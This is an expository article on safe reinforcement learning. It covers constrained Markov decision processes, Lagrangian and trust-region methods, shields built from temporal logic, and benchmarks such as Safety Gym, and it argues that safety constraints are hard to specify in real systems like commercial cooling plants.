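# Specified constraints in safe reinforcement learning and why they are hard to obtain

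## How constraints enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the program's behaviour within acceptable bounds during training, afterwards, or both. Most of its methods start from a *specified constraint*, which is a safety requirement, including its limit, that somebody gives the learner before training in a form a machine can check. For example, the constraint could be "at most one collision in a hundred trips" or a logical formula stating that a tank never overflows.

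An agent that breaks a correct constraint commits a *satisfaction failure*. In a *specification failure*, the agent obeys the constraint, but people still judge the outcome unsafe because the constraint does not capture what they meant by safe. The methods below assume the constraint is correct, so they address only satisfaction failures. They differ in how strictly they enforce the constraint and in whether they enforce it during training or only afterwards.

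### Agent, policy and reward

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of the environment (for a delivery robot, its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby) and picks an *action*, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and returns a number called the *reward*. The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. It learns by adjusting the policy to increase the total reward.

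Researchers call this model a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. They usually give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a discount factor γ just below 1 at each step, and they judge a policy π by its expected return J(π), the average discounted total reward. The agent does not know how the environment will respond, so it learns by trying actions, including bad ones.

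The simplest way to discourage unsafe behavior is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it occurs, but choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and accumulated very large safety penalties, while with a weight of 5 it stayed in the safe zone but never learned to earn any reward.

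### The constrained Markov decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) keeps the two concerns apart. Beside the reward it has a *cost function* C, which assigns a number to each state and action, higher for more unsafe ones, and a *threshold* d, the largest cumulative cost that the constraint permits. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

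In a constrained Markov decision process, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost stays within a threshold. A designer can add more cost functions, each with its own threshold. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If there are few states and the designer knows how the environment responds, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. A robot with dozens of continuous joint readings and unknown dynamics needs a learning method instead.

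Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 per trip and has a 0.03 probability of a collision. The slow route earns 6 with no risk of collision. A collision has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and the threshold for expected cost per trip is 0.01. Always taking the fast route gives an expected cost of three times the threshold, while always taking the slow route earns less reward than the constraint allows. The best policy chooses the fast route with probability p. Its expected cost is 0.03p, which reaches the threshold at p = 1/3, and its expected reward is then 6 + 4/3, or about 7.33.

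The constraint limits only the average risk across trips, so the robot runs three times the permitted risk on the trips when it drives fast. That may be acceptable if the risk is gearbox wear, but it is hard to justify if the risk is injury to someone on the fast route. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, give this as a reason why CMDPs often do not suit highly safety-critical uses.

### The Lagrangian method

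A popular way to solve a CMDP turns the threshold back into a penalty, but lets the training procedure find the size of the penalty. The price per unit of cost is the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, and the agent maximises

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between two steps. The agent first improves its policy at the current price, as if its reward were the original reward minus λ times the cost. The procedure then estimates the expected cost of that policy and adjusts the price, with α as the step size:

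$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the threshold, falls while the cost is below it, and never drops under zero.

In the two-route case, the reward after the collision penalty is 10 − 0.03λ for the fast route and 6 for the slow route. These are equal when λ = 4/0.03, which penalizes each collision by about 133 units of reward. Loosening the limit raises the best attainable reward at the same rate, so moving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.011 would add about 0.13.

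If λ starts at 0, the step size is 1,000, and the agent finds the best policy for each value of λ, it drives fast at first. Its collision rate exceeds the limit by 0.02, so λ rises by 20. After seven such rounds λ reaches 140, where driving slowly is better. The collision rate then falls 0.01 below the limit, λ drops to 130, the agent drives fast again, and λ rises to 150. From then on λ cycles through 150, 140 and 130, and the agent drives slowly in two rounds out of three. Averaged over these rounds, that is the right mixture, but no single round has the right policy, and the first seven all had three times the permitted collision rate. A fixed penalty would do no better. The agent would always drive fast at λ = 100 and always slowly at λ = 150, and at the break-even value it would have no reason to prefer the one-third mixture to any other.

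Achiam and colleagues saw the same troubles in simulation. Their Lagrangian baseline usually ended up within the threshold but sometimes exceeded it during training. In one task, the four-legged robot roughly kept the constraint until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its costs grew faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 enforced the constraint in the simplest tasks but greatly reduced the reward.

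Recent work tries to steady the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop that regulates the cost, and borrows a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain update above is a special case of this method, as is an earlier variant based on the PID controllers common in industry. The new controller reduced the oscillation, though so far only in simulated environments. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a capped multiplier that changes from episode to episode at deployment. It sets the cap by testing a series of fixed multipliers and taking the largest up to which the agent still earned more than 75% of its unpenalised return. The cap was 1 in one navigation task and 30 in another, so a multiplier that works in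 one environment is a poor guide to what will work in another.

A single multiplier also gives the constraint the same weight in every state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for automated driving, learns a separate multiplier for each state. The multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite on the boundary of the constraint, and infinite (in practice, above a set cut-off) where the constraint can no longer be met. This extra detail may not be necessary. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), the multiplier should in theory depend on state and action, but in that paper's tests a single number grew large enough to enforce the constraint.

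### Constrained policy optimisation

The Lagrangian method offers a constraint-satisfying policy only at convergence. Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) so that every policy during training would also come close to satisfying the constraints. At each update, CPO considers only policies near the current one, a set called the *trust region*. It measures how far apart two policies are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as their action probabilities differ more. Within the trust region, CPO picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost stays within the threshold. These estimates come from data gathered with the old policy, so they are reliable only for policies similar to it.

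How wrong can the estimates be? If the trust region has size δ, the cost of the new policy obeys

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε measures how much the cost changes, in the worst state, if the agent picks one action by the new policy and then goes back to the old one. The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes roughly 0.07.

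In practice, CPO therefore adds safeguards. It solves a simplified version of the update and shortens the step until the estimated constraint holds. If the agent already violates the constraint and no permitted step leads back, the algorithm makes an update that only reduces the cost. It can also leave a margin by adding to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. In tests with a point mass, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, CPO brought the cost close to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian baseline overshot or overcorrected.

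Later methods keep the trust region but change how the policy is updated within it. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first updates the policy to increase reward, then projects the result back to the closest policy that meets the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) describes a 2025 method, C-TRPO, which builds the constraint into the measure of distance so that updates become cautious near the boundary. Some recent methods, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), still build on the original scheme.

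### Limits on every step and on probability

A designer may want to limit something other than an expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven forms of constraint and records, for each published algorithm, whether its theory covers training, the finished policy, or neither. The table merges forms that differ only in detail.

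| Form | What must hold | Where the theory offers a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The average total stays within the threshold | Mostly after convergence; none for CPO and the common Lagrangian algorithms |
| Chance constraint | The probability of entering any unsafe state during an episode stays within the threshold | During training and after, under strong assumptions or approximations |
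| Expected cost at each step | The average cost of every step stays within that step's threshold | Mostly during training and after |
| Cumulative cost with probability 1 | The total stays within the threshold in practically every episode | After convergence |
| Cost at each step with probability 1 | Every single step stays within its threshold | Mostly during training and after |

The bound above applies to CPO's exact update. The algorithm that people run only approximates that update, so the entry for CPO may seem inconsistent with the bound.

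Some of these forms can replace others. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so an ordinary CMDP that limits the expected number also limits the probability. But this limit can be much too strict. A robot that enters a danger zone on 1% of its trips and stays there for ten steps each time has a probability of 0.01 but an expected number of 0.1, so it would meet a limit of 0.01 on the probability but violate the same limit on the expected number.

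A limit on total cost can be expressed as a limit on each step if the agent tracks how much of the total remains. For example, if an episode has an undiscounted cost limit of 5 and the agent has already incurred 3, its next step may cost at most 2. An agent that stays within the remaining amount at every step cannot exceed the limit for the episode. Wachi and colleagues use this method to show that the per-step forms are more general, and they expect them to be easier to handle.

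Stricter limits reduce reward. In the two-route example, a limit that must hold with probability 1 rules out the fast route, so the robot earns 6 instead of 7.33. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) offers a compromise by limiting the cost in every state with high probability rather than certainty. It uses a trust region and a recovery update much like CPO's.

Whether training itself must be safe depends on where it happens. A crash in a simulator does no damage. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) points out that most safe-learning methods reduce the risk from the trained agent but leave exploration unprotected, even though a physical machine may break before it finishes exploring. Protecting exploration requires some prior knowledge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues,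 2022) describes several methods with probabilistic guarantees that start from a small set of states the designer has judged safe and expand it as they gather evidence.

### Temporal logic and shields

Some requirements are hard to express as a running total because they concern the order of events, such as "Whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such statements. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from basic statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the valve is open", and combines them using "and", "not" and the time operators "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". A *labelling function* maps what the agent observes to the basic statements that hold. The most important formulas here are those that forbid something, where a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to prove a violation.

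A *shield* enforces such a formula by blocking or replacing actions that could, according to a model, lead to a violation. Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for computer systems that react to their surroundings, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought them into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. The learner is trained to save heating energy, but is not given the relationship between energy use and water level.

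The designer builds the shield before training. A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the rule is currently in play (for instance, how long ago the valve switched), and combines it with a rough model of the tank. The result is a game between two players. The environment may choose any water level that the model allows, and the agent answers with an action. Working backwards from the violations, the program finds the winning region W, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The rule for an action a is then

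$$\text{allow } a \iff \delta(g,\ell,a)\in W,$$

where g is the current state of the game, ℓ the current label and δ the function that gives the next game state.

For the tank, the rule bars the agent from opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in with none flowing out, filling the tank. The shield's rule is computed in advance, whereas an agent trained with a penalty for overflowing learns this only after some overflows. The shield blocks an action only if its model contains some course of events in which that action leads to a violation, so it interferes as little as the model permits.

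The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or correct its choice afterward. With correction, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must then stay on after training. Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods into those that replace an unsafe action with some safe one, those that move it to the nearest safe one, and those that remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. They compared all three on balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor drone. All three kept the system safe, and the first had the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Giving the agent a small penalty each time the safety check intervened helped it learn.

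Shields of this kind give the strongest guarantee available. It holds from the start of training, for any learning algorithm, regardless of how well the agent has learned. But the agent must start in a safe state, and the shield's model must cover all relevant behavior of the real system, which requires sensors that report the labels correctly. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists.

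A shield that allows no risk would permanently block the fast delivery route, and in many environments it would leave the agent no permitted actions. Probabilistic shields allow some risk. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield allows an action if the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, when the agent takes that action and then follows a cautious backup policy, stays below an allowance for the current step. The allowances over all steps add up to at most the total permitted risk. A total of 0.01 would still block the fast route, because the shield checks each action separately and the route's risk of 0.03 is too high. The one-third mixture meets the same overall limit and earns more reward, but it exposes some trips to the higher risk, which checking each action prevents.

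What such a shield can guarantee depends on what the designer knows about the environment. Goodall and Belardinelli treat three cases. If the true transition probabilities are known, the risk limit holds from the start of training. If the agent has to estimate them, the limit holds with high probability, but only after the agent has tried every action, including the dangerous ones, many times in every state. The number of tries needed grows with the square of how far ahead the shield must look. If the agent instead learns the risk directly, without a model, the limit is guaranteed only once learning has converged.

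Their tests on small problems, such as grid worlds and a simple Pacman, broadly support this. The versions that had to learn the risk reached the required safety probability in almost every environment, and most of the misses were in the larger ones. CPO and two Lagrangian methods were less consistent. The version with full knowledge also did well, though in a media-streaming task its measured safety probability was 0.951 against a target of 0.96, a gap within measurement error. For the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, the rule "once a diver is aboard, surface within 30 steps" already requires an automaton with 31 states. In that game, the agent plans using a model learned by a neural network, and it earned more reward than the rival methods with a low rate of violations. The formal guarantee holds only to the extent that this model is accurate.

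## The assumption that the constraint is already known

Even with a perfect model of Seaquest, the shield would guarantee only that the submarine follows the rule somebody wrote for it. The rule's 30-step limit for surfacing may be too long, or the rule may omit some other danger, and proving theorems about the shield will not uncover either error.

All the constraint forms described so far assume that the constraint is already known. Wachi and colleagues divide safe reinforcement learning into two steps, formulating the problem and optimising a policy. In all seven of their formulations, the designer finishes the first step by supplying a cost function or a set of unsafe states, together with one or more thresholds, before the algorithm starts.

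### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that this assumption matters has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A guarantee in safe reinforcement learning covers only the written constraint.
2. To write a constraint, a designer needs a list of hazards, a formal statement of each one, a way to detect violations, and a limit.
3. Each of these is hard to obtain outside a simulator.
4. If any of them is missing or wrong, an agent can satisfy the written constraint and still do something that people judge unsafe.
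5. So a formal guarantee may not deliver the safety that people wanted.

Some simple probability shows what premise 1 implies. Let V be the event that the agent violates the written constraint on a given trip, and H the event that the trip has an outcome people judge unsafe. Then

$$P(H)=P(H\cap V)+P(H\cap \bar V)\;\le\;P(V)+P(H\cap \bar V).$$

A guarantee limits P(V) but not the last term, the probability that the agent obeys the constraint and the outcome is still unsafe. Suppose a delivery robot collides with something on at most 1% of its trips, as its constraint requires, but on another 5% it blocks a wheelchair ramp, which the constraint does not mention. Up to 6% of trips are then unsafe. An algorithm that cut the collision limit to a tenth would lower that maximum only to 5.1%.

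A self-driving car illustrates Premise 2. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a post introducing a benchmark of that name, describes a car that earns reward for reaching its destination quickly, while its designers constrain its driving for traffic safety. To turn "traffic safety" into a constraint, somebody must first list the hazards, such as following the car ahead too closely. They must then define "too closely", perhaps as a gap of less than two seconds. The car needs sensors that can measure the gap at night and in rain. Somebody must also decide how much close following to allow, since a limit of zero might make it impossible to join a busy motorway. In a constrained Markov decision process, the list and the definitions determine the cost function C, the sensors supply its value at each step, and the limit is the threshold d. With a shield, the labelling function detects the hazards.

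Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and its strength varies from case to case. The hot-water tank in the previous section has two hazards, overflowing and running dry, and one gauge detects both. A cooling plant has many more hazards, and nobody can be sure of having listed every hazard for a robot that moves among people. The conclusion is also modest. A guarantee that covers only the written constraint still removes one source of harm, so it is worth having.

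### Specification failure, satisfaction failure and bad rewards

Safety Gym has an example of each kind of failure. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced it as a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must do a job while avoiding dangerous objects and areas. In one task, the robot drives to a series of goal positions and must stay out of circular danger areas on the floor. The scene also contains a vase. Ray and colleagues describe vases as fragile objects, but at the easier of the two constrained levels the robot is not penalized for hitting one.

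A robot that avoids every circle and knocks over the vase therefore has a cost of zero. If the owner of the room wanted the vase intact, this is a specification failure that a better learning algorithm would not prevent. The omission here is deliberate, since hitting vases has a cost in the harder level, but a designer working on a real room could leave the vase out by accident.

The satisfaction failure comes from the same paper's experiments, where CPO exceeded the cost limit in nearly all of the 18 constrained environments. On average, it exceeded the limit by 59% as much as an agent trained without a constraint, compared with about 2 to 3% for two Lagrangian methods. The simulator counted the costs exactly and the agents had access to them, so the failure came from the learning. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors in CPO, though they also left out the learned failure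 predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used.

A badly designed reward is a separate problem from an incomplete constraint. If a delivery robot earns reward for each metre it drives instead of each parcel it delivers, it may circle the block all day without hitting anything. The robot satisfies a complete constraint but delivers no parcels, and the remedy is to change the reward. The two problems can also occur together. A large bonus for speed might lead the robot to cut through a playground that the constraint does not mention. If people would want to rule out an outcome whatever job the robot was doing, it belongs in the constraint. Correcting only the bonus would leave the constraint incomplete for the next task.

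These problems also differ in how easy they are to spot. In a satisfaction failure, the recorded cost is above the limit. If the robot is useless, the people waiting for parcels will notice. In a specification failure, the recorded reward and cost can both look excellent, so someone has to notice the harm some other way.

### Three meanings of "unknown constraint"

The phrase "unknown constraint" can refer to any of three situations, which need different remedies.

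*The agent can measure the cost but cannot predict it.* A robot with a slip sensor may detect the slippery parts of a floor only when it drives over them. CPO and the Lagrangian methods are designed for this case because they estimate expected cost from experience, without needing a formula for it. But the agent has to incur costs to learn about them. According to Ray and colleagues, this fundamentally limits standard methods that neither learn a model of the environment nor store past experience for reuse.

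*Nobody measures the cost.* In this case people can say what they want, but no instrument measures whether they got it. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The survey points out that the robot can carry out every motion successfully without establishing that the cup is clean, so cleanliness "needs its own observable criterion". The same applies to a safety rule such as "leave no detergent in the cup", which anyone can understand but the robot's joint sensors cannot check. Without a cost value at each step, the methods in the previous section have nothing to estimate.

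*Nobody has put the requirement into words.* It may have seemed too obvious to mention, or the situation may never have come up. A family might not think to forbid the robot from setting a cup of boiling water beside a toddler until it does so. A better sensor would not have helped, because nobody had told the designer what to detect.

A new sensor, or a cost function learned from people's judgments, can help with an unmeasured cost. For an unstated requirement, the information has to come from somewhere other than the designer's list, such as the behaviour of people who already do the job safely. When researchers claim that an algorithm handles unknown constraints, it is worth checking whether the agent receives a cost signal during training. If it does, somebody has already identified the requirement and found a way to measure the cost.

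### What the benchmarks count

Researchers usually compare safe-learning algorithms on simulated tasks where these problems do not arise. By 2022, Safety Gym had become one of the most popular public benchmarks (*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, a 2022 survey). Later benchmarks that build on it include *GUARD* (2023) and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which was presented with a library of 16 algorithms.

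After every action in Safety Gym, the simulator returns an observation, a reward and a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element that carries a constraint. In the standard tasks, each cost is 1 if that kind of unsafe interaction occurred at that step and 0 otherwise. For their experiments, Ray and colleagues merged these costs into one signal, which is 1 if anything unsafe happened at that step, and limited its expected sum to 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The table lists what the two benchmarks count.

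| Element | Benchmark | What incurs a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, a circle on the floor | Both | The robot enters the circle |
| Vase, a small block standing for a fragile object | Both | The robot touches or moves it |
| Pillar, a fixed obstacle | Both | The robot touches it |
| Gremlin, a moving object | Both | The robot touches it |
| Button | Safety Gym | The robot presses a wrong one |
| Boundary wall in the circle task | Safety-Gymnasium | The robot crosses it from the inside |
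| Speed | Safety-Gymnasium | Cost computed from the robot's speed in the plane |
| Finger joints of a robot hand | Safety-Gymnasium | A joint leaves its permitted range, such as −10° to 10° |

The merged signal in Safety Gym counts unsafe steps, which is a crude measure of harm. A step in which a robot touches a vase while standing in a danger area adds 1 to the count, the same as either violation alone. Ten steps in one danger area count the same as ten brief brushes with vases. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) criticises the usual cost measure for treating rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and proposes also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps. This distinguishes prolonged violations from occasional ones, but a single unsafe step can still do more damage than a long run.

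All four things that premise 2 requires are easy to obtain here. Whoever builds the environment places the hazards in it, so the list of hazards is complete. The formal statement is a short piece of code, and the designer of a new task often does not even write it. In an introductory example, Safety-Gymnasium's developers remark that cost calculation "is based on objects, so it's automatic". The simulator stores every object's position, so it detects every violation without error. It also does much of the agent's perception. In Safety-Gymnasium, each simulated lidar (a distance sensor) responds to only one class of object, so the vase lidar detects only vases. The limit is a number that the experimenter chooses.

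Other simulators also make the designer's job easy. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a guide to the driving simulator MetaDrive, describes a cost that the simulator returns after each step. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) went further with *safe-control-gym*, which lets an algorithm query the constraints as symbolic formulas.

As a result, scores on these benchmarks measure only satisfaction failures. Any behavior that the cost function does not penalize counts as safe, even when the scene contains an object that the designers call fragile. The newer benchmark still has the unprotected vase. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example*, the line of code that adds it sets `is_constrained=False`. To detect a specification failure, a benchmark needs a second measure of safety that the agent does not see during training. Ray and colleagues describe an earlier set of small puzzles,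 AI Safety Gridworlds, that worked this way. The agent received a visible reward, and a hidden performance function measured whether it had reached its objective safely.

Testing with a known cost is still useful because researchers need a fixed standard to compare algorithms, and satisfying a known constraint is still difficult. In one of the tasks that Ji and colleagues tested, a simulated car has to press the right buttons. Six of eight constrained algorithms exceeded the limit, one by a factor of 5.5, and the two that kept within it earned almost no reward. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark does not cover every form of constraint. In particular, it does not fully include requirements that concern people working alongside AI systems, which they consider paramount in such work.

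### Are constraints easier to write than rewards?

One objection to the argument is that constraints are at least an improvement, because people find it easier to state limits than to design a reward. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with the game company Ubisoft and wanted a practical way to tell computer-controlled characters how to behave.

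They first measured how hard it is to do this with rewards alone. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. For each requirement they subtracted a penalty from the reward, trying seven weights from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, the character met it at all seven weights and also did well at reaching the goal at many of them. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights produced a character that met both requirements and did well at reaching the goal. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. Each combination took a separate training run of 3 million steps.

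Their alternative is to let the designer state how often an event may happen. The cost is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. If Z is the sum of the discount weights, $\sum_t\gamma^t$, over an episode, the expected cumulative cost is

$$J_C(\pi)=Z\cdot \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{event}),$$

where the probability refers to a step drawn at random from the agent's behaviour, with later steps given less weight. Dividing by Z turns the threshold into a rate between 0 and 1, such as 0.01 for lava. In practice, Roy and colleagues dropped the discounting here and used the plain average over a batch of steps. The rate has an obvious meaning, whereas a threshold on an arbitrary cost often does not. They mention an earlier study whose authors had to train an unconstrained agent first, just to learn what range of costs to expect.

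A Lagrangian method then adjusted the weights during training. It met each of five requirements when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time. When they imposed all five at once, the agent satisfied them but failed to do its main task. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint. They solved this by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and letting that constraint's multiplier also increase the weight of the main reward. Within 10 million steps, the agent then learned to do the task while satisfying all five original constraints. The method also worked on a much larger map with four constraints, though training took up to 50 million steps.

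These results strongly support the claim that limits are easier to set than penalty weights, but they have little bearing on the rest of premise 2. The designers chose which events to limit, and the game reported after each step whether each event had occurred. A game engine can always detect whether a character is standing in lava, but a robot in a kitchen has no comparable way to detect whether it is frightening a child. Having a clear unit also does not determine what the limit should be. A limit of 0.01 allows an average of ten steps in lava per thousand, which may be fine in a video game, but the same rate of violations may be intolerable for a robot near a staircase.

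### Would a good enough reward make constraints unnecessary?

A second, opposite objection starts from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set out in their textbook on reinforcement learning. According to this hypothesis, a reward function can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. If the reward counts every harm at its true weight, the best policy for that reward makes the right trade-offs, and a separate constraint can't improve it but may make it worse.

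The delivery robot from the previous section shows the appeal of this view, since a designer who knew the true harm of a collision would not need a threshold. The robot's fast route earns 10 with a 0.03 probability of collision, and its slow route earns 6 with no risk. If a collision does 50 units of harm, the fast route is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, and the robot should always take it. A threshold of 0.01 on expected collisions would force the robot to use the slow route on two trips out of three, reducing its average value to 6.83. If a collision does 1,000 units of harm, the fast route is worth −20, and the robot should never take it. The same threshold would still allow the fast route on one trip in three, which would give an average of −2.67 instead of the 6 earned by always taking the slow route.

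Designers rarely know the right penalty. Ray and colleagues argue that there is no way to work it out from a desired level of safety and check it before training. A fixed penalty also does nothing to ensure that the agent behaves safely while it is still learning. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions in cost bring no meaningful benefit. A threshold captures this directly, whereas an agent with a fixed penalty keeps giving up reward to reduce the cost further. Roy and colleagues argue that even if the hypothesis is correct and a suitable reward always exists, that reward may be too complex for a person to write.

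Ray and colleagues also expect constraints to carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

But even a perfect reward would not solve the original problem. To penalize a robot for blocking a wheelchair ramp, somebody must think of the ramp, define what counts as blocking it and give the robot a way to detect that it has done so. The designer no longer has to set a limit on the harm, but must choose the size of the penalty instead. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that mistakes in a cost function can make an agent unsafe just as mistakes in a reward can, so adding constraints merely moves the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data with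 the same techniques they use to learn rewards. That is a reasonable answer, but it means no longer assuming that somebody has already written the constraint.

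## Listing everything that must not happen

Whoever writes a constraint must first work out what it should forbid. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report that a facility manager can easily tell whether a particular situation violates a constraint, but that listing every constraint in advance is very difficult, especially in a mathematical form that an agent can use.

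A manager judging a single case can see its details and has to decide only that case, but a list of constraints must be right for every situation the agent might bring about, including ones nobody has seen. Experience with an older controller may not help much. In the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, the rule-based controller kept many of its settings the same throughout the recorded data, so nobody had needed to say which other settings would be unacceptable. A reinforcement learning agent tries whatever the list allows and keeps what earns the most reward.

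Watching the agent fills the gaps slowly. Suppose a hazard arises in a fraction p of the agent's steps, independently each time. The probability that it never appears in n steps is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

In a three-month test, an agent that acts every five minutes on alternate days takes about 13,000 steps. A hazard that arises once in 10,000 steps, or about once in 35 days of operation, has a 27% chance of never appearing during the test, and if it does appear, somebody still has to notice it.

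Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, describe the problem more generally. They write that in many cases the system operator or product manager assumes the safety constraints without specifying them. Logs of past operation are also likely to contain very few violations, so a designer cannot easily recover the missing constraints from data. They give no figures for how often constraints go unspecified, and three of them also worked on the cooling project, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Their benchmark tasks use constraints fixed in advance, such as limits on the position and acceleration of a cart that balances a pole.

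### Two cooling plants

The cooling project is an unusually well-documented attempt to write such a list for a working system. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, tested an agent called BCOOLER at two sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

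Each plant chills water, which cools the air inside the buildings. Trane's existing controller followed hand-written rules for switching equipment on and off and choosing its settings. BCOOLER read 50 measurements every five minutes and recommended up to 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the energy the plant used.

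The test at each site lasted three months. BCOOLER and the existing controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover. The team then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this as evidence from two field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

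BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on its observations. An action constraint limits what the agent may command, so the agent can check it before acting and never violate it. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, for example by requiring the supply water to stay at or below 45°F. The reading depends on the weather and the demand for cooling as well as the agent's action, so the agent has to predict whether an action will meet the limit.

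At each step, BCOOLER generated about 100,000 actions that met the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each action. If a reading had an upper limit u, BCOOLER kept the action only if

$$\mu+\sigma\le u,$$

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Disagreement among the networks therefore made the agent more cautious. From the actions that remained, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again with an allowance for uncertainty.

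This procedure prevents satisfaction failures if the predictions are accurate, but it cannot detect that a constraint is missing from the list. The list came from earlier work on cooling Google's data centres and from numerous discussions with Trane and the facility managers, who had never needed to express constraints so rigorously. The managers could tolerate small violations of the observation constraints, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values for these violations. This ruled out the simpler approach of subtracting a penalty from the reward.

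### One constraint in detail

Some of the constraints were complicated. Luo and colleagues give the example of a limit on one temperature that depends on six other quantities, a mixture of measurements and values that the facility manager sets. The formula makes sense if it limits the temperature w of the chilled water according to the outdoor temperature x, since a building can usually manage with warmer water in cool weather. On that reading, the manager chooses one water temperature for mild weather and another for hot weather, and the first step is to find a target r on the straight line through them:

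$$r=w_{\text{mild}}+\frac{x-x_{\text{mild}}}{x_{\text{hot}}-x_{\text{mild}}}\,\big(w_{\text{hot}}-w_{\text{mild}}\big).$$

The limit on the water is then

$$w\le\min\big(w_{\text{max}},\;3+\max(w_{\text{hot}},\,\min(w_{\text{mild}},\,r))\big).$$

Suppose the manager wants the water at 50°F when it is 60°F outside, and at 42°F when it is 80°F outside. The water must never exceed 50°F.

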